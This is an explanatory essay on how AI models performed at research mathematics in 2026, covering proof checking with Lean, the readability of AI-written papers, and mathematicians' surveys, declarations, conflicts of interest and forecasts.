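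AI objections also need checking, as Persiflage warns, because even a reasonable-sounding one can be mistaken. APPSO reports that readers questioned whether Alpöge's proof kept the errors in certain sums over primes small enough. Rubinstein ran the independent checker nanoda on all 1,484,729 declarations that the five main theorems depend on, and it found no errors. The Lean proof already controls those sums, so any such objection must be about the explanation.

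### How often people are wrong

Famous human proofs have contained serious mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions have different colors. Percy Heawood did not find the error until 1890. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but checking exposed a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the following year.

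It is much harder to say how often this happens in ordinary papers. De Toffoli and Duede, for example, give no rate for the small mistakes they describe. Counting retractions would miss errors that authors quietly correct and errors in papers that few people read closely. A fair comparison would also have to separate a wrong sign that a reader can fix from a gap that leaves the theorem unproved.

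Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath, in which mathematicians checked problems that models had flagged, found fatal errors in 42% of the problems, far more than earlier human reviews had suggested. These were test questions, not refereed papers, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate in journals. But mathematicians had written and reviewed the questions, and the reviewers had missed most of the errors. The audit is better evidence than the Masullo case that AI can help find human mistakes, because people confirmed each error.

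Humans and AI models can also make different kinds of errors. Many of the failed AI proofs in First Proof's second round skipped the hardest step, sometimes by citing a theorem that didn't exist. A specialist who knows an author's earlier work can often guess which parts of a new paper need close reading. Polished writing and confident citations are much weaker signs that the author understood the argument when the author is a model.

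### When a wrong answer matters

If a computer can check the result, a model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing a valid Lean proof. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and 300 have a 95% chance. At $300 per attempt, the average cost of a proof would be $30,000. The wrong attempts use computing time, but no mathematician has to read them. The same applies to a counterexample that a short program can check.

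Repeated runs only help if the model has some chance of success. They didn't help GPT-6 Astra with most of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, although two to five attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of 1%.

Finding errors takes much more time when a person has to do it. Most of OpenAI's October papers have no Lean proof of their main theorem, and Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that the collection contains "retraction-worthy errors". In a few hours, a model can produce a plausible proof that takes a specialist weeks to assess. If only a few such proofs in a hundred are correct, reading them all may take longer than working on the problem directly.

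Lean also can't check whether a result is new or whether a citation supports the claim next to it. For these questions, running the model again gives the mathematician another answer to check by hand.

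## Choosing questions, explaining proofs and building theories

Besides proving statements, mathematicians choose questions, invent definitions, organize results into theories and explain proofs so that others can use them. In 2026, models were much worse at explaining their proofs than at finding them, although they explained them better when asked to. There is less evidence about choosing questions and building theories, because a person wrote the question in almost every trial.

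### Reading the Unique Games proof

Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, and few people were better prepared to read OpenAI's proof of it. She started reading on the night it was released. In messages to her husband, Scott Aaronson, which he published, she compares the paper to something written by a person on psychedelics and says that nobody could read it without AI help.

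Some of Moshkovitz's complaints were specific. She said the paper mentions earlier work without explaining how the proof can use it despite known impossibility results, often cites irrelevant work, and scatters its central claims. For example, she wanted to know how often the proof's noise test accepts a genuine table and how often it can accept a false one, since the test is useful only if these rates differ. Although she is a specialist, she couldn't find the answers unaided. She asked GPT-6 Astra, which pieced together reasonable versions of both claims from different parts of the paper.

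Other readers had similar trouble with the rest of the October release. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) found "tremendous ideas" in papers that were "atrociously written". Volunteers have started to rewrite the papers and complete their citations on *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a site open to everyone from students to professors.

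The three results announced on 20 November differ in how well people understand them. Tao found the Euler paper readable and the Navier–Stokes paper only technically so. The Riemann proof was understood even less, because it came with only fragments of explanation. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that by early December Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, had given a talk on the proof that nearly overfilled the lecture theatre. The turnout suggests interest more than understanding, but specialists outside Anthropic were at least starting to explain the proof to each other.

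### A limit of the models or of the task?

Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games paper and got one. Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, asks why OpenAI didn't do the same. If one request could improve the paper, some of its faults came from how OpenAI prepared it rather than from the limits of what models can do.

Claude's August paper on the zeros of the zeta function also suggests that models can write well. Claude's introduction starts with Riemann's 1859 memoir. It explains that Riemann thought the hypothesis very likely but didn't need it for his purpose, then turns to what mathematicians have proved since. A good human author might begin the same way. But history is easier to write than an explanation of a new argument, and a rewrite like Fortnow's starts from a proof that already exists.

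Other evidence, including the poor exposition scores in First Proof's October round, points to a real weakness. Astra's paper on quantum games, for example, barely commented on the crucial step. Asking a model to write more clearly can fix the order of its claims, but it may not fix a poorly explained step, because the model has to identify which step will puzzle a reader.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, describes AI solutions as often cryptic and poorly motivated, with unnecessary complications. But he adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians' own work often goes through a similar stage before they clean it up. Comparing OpenAI's October papers with published human papers therefore means comparing drafts with finished work. Huiberts thinks the failure was publishing the drafts, since anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps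 are new. A journal would send such a paper back for revision.

The evidence fits a mix of the two explanations. Models can organize an argument much better than the October papers did, but they are less reliable at explaining why anyone would think of it. You could test this by giving some specialists the original Unique Games paper and others Claude's version, then asking both groups to adapt the proof to a related problem.

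Mathematicians have had little reason to run such tests, because they give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit similar to that for new proofs. Tao, quoted by McBurnett, also wants more credit for the later work that gives a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

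### Papers that build on AI results

A proof's ideas are usable if other people can prove new things with them. The unit distance disproof passed this test. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. By 1 August, about ten weeks after the announcement, OpenAI had listed five further papers by a total of twelve authors, most of whom were not among the nine mathematicians who had examined the original proof.

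One of the five, by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov, disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. More precisely, for every set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts grows almost as fast as n². Adding pairs of numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 19 different results, but multiplying them gives 42. With the first ten powers of 2, from 1 to 512, multiplying gives 19 results and adding gives 55. The original problem was about distances, so this result about arithmetic took the work well beyond it.

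Another of the papers, by Saha, Xu and Ye, concerns how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. Comparing every pair of n points takes about n² steps. The paper shows that no method can be much faster when the number of dimensions grows with n, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since disproved, so the stronger one is false too. The paper's reasoning can still be correct, but it no longer rules out a much faster method.

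OpenAI chose this list, and the titles alone don't show how much each paper relied on the model's idea. The influence is clearer in the Riemann proof, because Alpöge started from an idea in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's model therefore contributed to another company's proof, with the help of an expert who saw what was missing.

People helped make the ideas usable in both cases. The nine mathematicians had reduced the unit distance proof to a few pages, and Alpöge knew a classical method to compare the October idea with. Most papers in the October release haven't had this kind of attention. It is too early to say whether little work has built on them because their ideas are hard to reuse or because few people have read them.

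### What a formal library needs

Correct Lean code can also go unused. In February 2026, Math Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing while another team was already working on them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other team later tried to clean up Math Inc.'s code for eight dimensions but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value.

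Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so checking them again added little. Avigad and colleagues want formal code that mathematicians can use to generalize results, find connections and improve their concepts. Whether code is useful in these ways depends on choices that Lean's kernel doesn't check. For example, Lean would accept separate proofs that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for whole numbers, fractions and polynomials, or a single proof for every system in which multiplication works in the usual way. The single proof makes a better library.

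The choice of definitions matters just as much. If two projects define the same object differently, nobody can combine their theorems until someone proves the definitions equivalent. Avigad and colleagues warn that formalizing everything quickly and badly could be worse than not formalizing it, because it could discourage the careful work that a useful library needs.

A group of mathematicians who study Banach lattices has shown that AI can help with such a library. Banach lattices are spaces whose elements have both a size and an order, as functions do when you compare them point by point. David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to write code and put the core theory into a reusable Lean library within two months, then taught others to contribute. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that AI-written Lean code was extremely poor in February but improved dramatically over the next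 nine months. The sphere-packing case is therefore weaker evidence about the models available now.

People still make many of the important choices in the group's work. When Mitchell Taylor wants to explore the structure of a proof or a field, a person guides the definitions and statements while a model writes the code. When he only wants a quick check that a theorem is correct, the model works almost alone. Taylor thinks careful formalization by people may give the deepest understanding of a theorem, because they have to find the best way to state it. The group's experience is good evidence that a model can fill in a theory people have designed, but weaker evidence that it can design one.

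### Conjectures, definitions and theories

Computers were proposing conjectures before language models could do research mathematics. In 2021 researchers at the Technion in Israel described the Ramanujan Machine, a program that searches for formulas for numbers such as π and e. One of its formulas is e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))). Stopping at the 7 gives 2.7183, correct to four decimal places. People later proved several of the program's conjectures.

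Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that newer AI systems had, in some cases, formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. None of the new results it described was a major breakthrough by itself, though some were as good as results published in professional journals.

A program can generate as many true equations as you like, but a good conjecture also has to matter to other problems. There is little evidence that models can choose such questions. OpenAI's October trial, for example, started from about 4,000 existing problems. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quoted by Tao (2026), the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. The forecast about key ideas already looks doubtful, because Claude supplied one for the Riemann proof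 three weeks later.

The best example of a model inventing a mathematical object is probably the new code in the Unique Games proof. But the model built it for one proof, and a definition becomes part of a theory when people find that it explains other things too.

No AI model is known to have introduced a mathematical concept nearly as widely useful as the group, although few human mathematicians have either. Groups let mathematicians study the solutions of equations and the symmetries of crystals with the same theorems. The group was one of the new concepts of the 19th century. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) opens with the philosopher Howard Stein's description of that century as a second birth of the subject.

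The October release also did little to advance the largest existing theories. Calegari thinks it made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program in number theory. He adds that even solving all of them wouldn't complete number theory, just as the periodic table didn't complete chemistry.

The Riemann proof is harder to interpret. In March 2026 Tao said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares the fields that different proofs draw on. He writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, but he warns that he isn't a mathematician and generated the comparison automatically. The proof's chain of theta lifts may still turn out to be the kind of connection Tao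 had in mind.

None of this shows that models can't build theories. A model that finds a proof with existing tools doesn't need to invent new ones, and the trials rewarded proofs. Gasarch doubts that current language models can come up with new ideas, but also jokes that most mathematicians, like AI, just combine known ideas and write them up badly. Much human research does combine known methods, so we shouldn't require every model to produce a new theory when comparing models with typical experts.

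### The argument from understanding

Many mathematicians think that explanation isn't an optional extra, because the aim of mathematics is understanding. Cohn gives one of the fullest versions of this argument, which has five premises:

1. Answers can be useful, but people who lack understanding can't tell which answers they need or what to do with them.
2. Nobody gains a deep understanding passively. People have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.
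3. A discovery therefore becomes a substantial part of human knowledge only after its author has explained it and other people have absorbed it.
4. The main value of solving an open problem is the insight that the solution provides.
5. Current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people.

It follows that an AI proof nobody can understand is barely progress, even if it is correct. The fourth premise fits Cohn's own experience. He had tried for years to solve the sphere-packing problem for which Viazovska won the Fields Medal. He regards her success as a gain for him too, because it opened up work he could contribute to.

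One objection to the first premise is that the Riemann proof was useful before anyone understood it, because it turned every result that had assumed the hypothesis into a theorem. Cohn could reply that working out those consequences in advance had taken a lot of understanding. A surprising theorem without such preparation might be much less useful.

Cohn illustrates the third premise with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which has had little influence because other mathematicians couldn't fully understand it. The comparison with AI proofs is imperfect. Mathematicians disagreed for years about whether Mochizuki's proof was correct, so anyone who studied it risked wasting their time, whereas a reader of a computer-checked proof knows that the theorem is true. Understanding can also come soon after a bare answer, as it did within days for the Jacobian counterexample.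 But that counterexample fits on three lines, and explaining the Riemann proof takes far more work.

The fifth premise describes the models of September 2026 and could stop being true. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that even perfectly clear AI proofs wouldn't mean that AI had "solved" mathematics, since mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant areas and teach. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which people can grasp and use. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without understanding its main ideas, but AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

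William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces in the 20th century had the opposite problem. It contained major insights, but its proofs were incomplete, and two critics warned that such work could become a roadblock for others. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call a problem solved only when the solution is both logically correct and intelligible.

A remaining objection is that Cohn's argument assumes it is people who need to understand the mathematics. If models could use one another's proofs to choose and answer good questions, mathematical knowledge might keep growing while people understood less of it. Cohn's first premise would still apply to anyone who wanted to use the results, because they would need to know what to ask for.

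## What mathematicians themselves conclude

By September 2026, even prominent critics of AI companies accepted that models could solve major open problems. Mathematicians still disagree about whether this makes a model an expert and about what models will solve next. Their opinions are useful evidence because a specialist can tell which part of a proof was hard to find. But few have studied more than a handful of AI results closely, many have a career at stake or a connection to an AI company, and their forecasts have often been wrong.

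### Surveys

The most detailed figures come from a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). The three MIT graduate students who ran it had planned a questionnaire for their own department, but it spread beyond MIT. They received 268 anonymous replies, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

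*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces one survey question, which began by asking whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had changed. Nearly 70% said they had become less willing to stay, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation. Of those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind others in publishing.

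People who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of discouraged young mathematicians may be lower. But the survey ended before the Riemann proof, which may have discouraged more of them. The answers also don't show whether models match experts. A student might leave because models do better research, or because employers count papers and AI lets competitors write more of them.

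There is less evidence about other mathematicians. In its consultation, the advisory group AGMAI asked how companies should release results, not how good the models are. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at behavior rather than opinions, checking a week of new papers in two fields for statements about AI use. The count gives only a minimum for AI use, since some authors who use AI don't disclose it.

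A poll described by theHigherGeometer in November comes closer to measuring opinion. Anyone with a journal article from the past five years can rate statements about AI in mathematics and add their own statements. But participants choose which statements to rate, and after each rating they see how others voted, which could influence their later answers.

### Solving problems with and without an expert

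Some researchers think models have overtaken people at proving precisely stated theorems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

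The most persuasive testimony comes from critics of AI companies, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate what the models can do. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accuse AI companies of harming the subject, but they also say that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

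One objection is that models still fail on most open problems. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 it tried. But experts fail on most open problems too, and no mathematician has solved hundreds of them across many fields in a few weeks. This is a good reply on breadth and speed, but it doesn't show whether a model would beat the leading specialist on one problem if both had a year.

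Other mathematicians think models work best alongside people. Avigad and colleagues hope for a future in which mathematicians, AI and Lean work together, with the AI checking its formal proofs as it goes. Many people use models more modestly, and in interviews for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the most common use was learning techniques from unfamiliar fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, but AI can now quickly point him to the results he needs.

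The unit distance disproof and most of OpenAI's October results count against the idea that models need an expert's guidance. People who hold that view can point to the Riemann proof, which did involve an expert and is perhaps the hardest result so far. But nobody knows whether Claude could have found that proof alone, and guidance may matter less as models improve.

### Is solving problems what makes an expert?

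The Fields medalists argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and the medalists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) goes further and argues that the part of mathematics that machines now produce was always a residue of the work rather than its product.

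Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example that supports the medalists. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the differences between consecutive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. These numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers leads to a constant row of n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later.

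Gowers still refused to sign. He thinks mathematicians fall on a spectrum between solving problems in order to understand and seeking understanding in order to solve problems. He is nearer the second end and didn't want to tell others there that their temperament was wrong. If he is right, a model that solves problems better than these mathematicians has overtaken them at what they most want to do, even if it explains its proofs badly.

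Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects more strongly. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well", because ideas of understanding and valid proof have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is already too long for one person to absorb fully. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

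The medalists could reply that mathematicians had decades to absorb the classification. Tao warns in an article by The Decoder that results may now arrive faster than people can review them. So Nguyen's comparison depends on how much models can help mathematicians read proofs as well as find them.

### Judging results from private models

Some mathematicians object that outsiders can't properly assess a company's claims while its models, prompts and failures stay private. Harris (2026) says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that optimists and pessimists alike worry about industry publicity, which journalists often repeat uncritically. In October AGMAI, which had already asked companies to disclose prompts and failures, pressed OpenAI to stop delaying a release. AGMAI argued, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer, that everyone should have the same access and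 that the finished Lean proof left "no scientific reason" to wait.

Lean is also the best answer to this objection, because it lets outsiders check whether a theorem is true even when the model is private. But secrecy prevents them from judging how often a model succeeds, how much help it had and, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute, where its ideas came from.

### The Leiden Declaration and the Association for Human Mathematics

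The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 came out of a workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. The Next Web (2026) reports that a 17-member group, which included Harris, spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* listed 4,443 names by July.

The statement accepts AI as a tool. According to the Lorentz Center, it calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work. It also objects to companies using models that benefit from mathematical research for warfare and mass surveillance. Gowers preferred to set out his own position in a blog post instead of signing.

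The Association for Human Mathematics takes a harder line. Mathematicians founded it in September to protect their subject "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). Members promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematical texts generated by AI. They can also join an "AI-free caucus" and promise not to use AI models in research.

After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Its *Statements* (2026) rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics, calling the release "a demonstration of power". Around that time, the association's *Members* listed 808 people, 532 of them in the AI-free caucus, whose members promise to avoid AI in their own research. By 21 October, the association had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt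 Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About a third had not made that promise, so joining the association doesn't imply that a person thinks the models are useless.

Avigad and colleagues disagree with the association about the release. They criticize OpenAI's disregard for readers but think the papers contain "astonishing and important mathematics", and they want more partnerships with AI companies. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) recognized problems in the release that he had failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s. He overstated the results, describing every paper as the solution to a famous problem when OpenAI claimed only partial progress on many of them. Part of the disagreement with the association is about what it means to advance mathematics. For the association, it means advancing human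 understanding, which can lag far behind a list of proved theorems.

### Who has a stake in the answer

Many of the best-informed commentators have connections to AI companies, partly because the companies ask experts to try their models and check their proofs.

| Person or group | Connection | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Gowers | Free and early access to OpenAI's models, but no pay | Thinks models can clearly prove interesting theorems |
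| Tao | Has collaborated with the AI industry | Signed the medalists' declaration |
| Martin Hairer | Unpaid member of AGMAI | Signed the medalists' declaration |
| Daniel Litt | Checked a proof for OpenAI and spoke at its event | Thinks mathematicians must adapt urgently |
| Nguyen | Works for Google DeepMind | Rejects the medalists' objections |
| Alpöge | Works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI | Credits Claude with a decisive idea in the Riemann proof |
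| Association for Human Mathematics | Members promise not to work with AI companies | Rejects OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics |

These connections don't reliably predict what people think. Tao and Hairer both signed a declaration that criticizes the industry. Gowers also has a reason to resent the models, which removed one of the main motivations for his group's work on automatic theorem proving. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI prompted AGMAI's formation but says nobody outside the group takes part in its discussions.

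Mathematicians without company connections also have a stake in the answer, since their jobs may depend on it. Some of them share the belief that AI is progressing quickly. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, signed a letter on AI's risks to humanity. Tao supported it but couldn't sign because of his work with the industry. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says mathematicians can see for themselves how quickly AI is developing.

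### Forecasts that came too late

Several mathematicians and other commentators made statements that later events can test.

| Who and when | Forecast or assessment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tao, 2023 | AI could be a reliable research co-author by 2026 | Models contributed central ideas to papers in 2026, though with many errors |
| Litt, July 2025 | An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon | The proof appeared 16 months later |
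| Gasarch, January 2026 | The Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years | OpenAI released a proof nine months later |
| Schneier on Security, August 2026 | Models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians | OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September |
| Tao, October 2026 | People and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by about 2050 | The proof appeared the next month |

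Tao's 2023 forecast was roughly right, although "reliable" is somewhat too strong. The other four forecasts underestimated the models or how quickly they would improve. Writers tend to quote forecasts that failed badly, so the table doesn't show how accurate mathematicians' forecasts are on average. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) compares models with experienced mathematicians in general, and one solved problem can't settle that comparison.

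Litt's view changed with the evidence. In a February 2026 essay, he wrote that models could prove nontrivial steps in research but did best when similar results already existed, according to student slides by Yang, Mulat and Chen. By August he was giving a talk called "The End of Mathematics". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he described a worst case in which AI produced so much advanced research that there was little reason to keep human experts. He considered this unlikely.

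Aaronson has changed his mind even more. Twenty years ago, he would have said to panic about AI when it started solving Millennium Prize Problems. He now says he was wrong about how important AI would become, and he criticizes people who choose a harder test each time a model passes the last one. Sometimes a harder test is justified, as when Litt pointed out that olympiad medals don't show research ability. Agreeing on a new test before seeing the result makes it easier to tell whether the test is fair.

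### P versus NP

Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, both complexity theorists, believe that P and NP are different but disagree about whether a proof is near. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, after a week of AI results in his field, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

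Aaronson and Fortnow rely on different evidence. Recent progress supports Aaronson, since models have proved the Unique Games Conjecture and separated VP from VNP, the algebraic version of P versus NP. Fortnow is asking how a proof would work, and a method that succeeds on the algebraic version may not carry over to P versus NP itself. OpenAI's agents also tried P versus NP in September and found no proof.

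That failure is weak evidence for Fortnow's view, because OpenAI soon moved the agents to Navier–Stokes. The same effort failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was solved about 11 weeks later. In 2026, the lack of a visible approach was a poor guide to what models could solve. But the famous problems that were solved were the ones models could solve, so they don't show how hard the remaining ones are.

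### Checkable and open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will determine how fast it changes the world.

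Some evidence from mathematics supports this. A computer can check whether a model's Lean proof is correct, and developers can use the result in training. No program can judge as clearly whether a definition is useful or an explanation helps. In First Proof's October round, the best system was much better at proving than at explaining, which fits this pattern.

Models are also improving at some open-ended work. Mitchell Taylor's group, for example, found that they are getting better at writing reusable Lean code. To find out whether the gap is growing, researchers would need to have the same specialists grade proofs and explanations from several generations of models.
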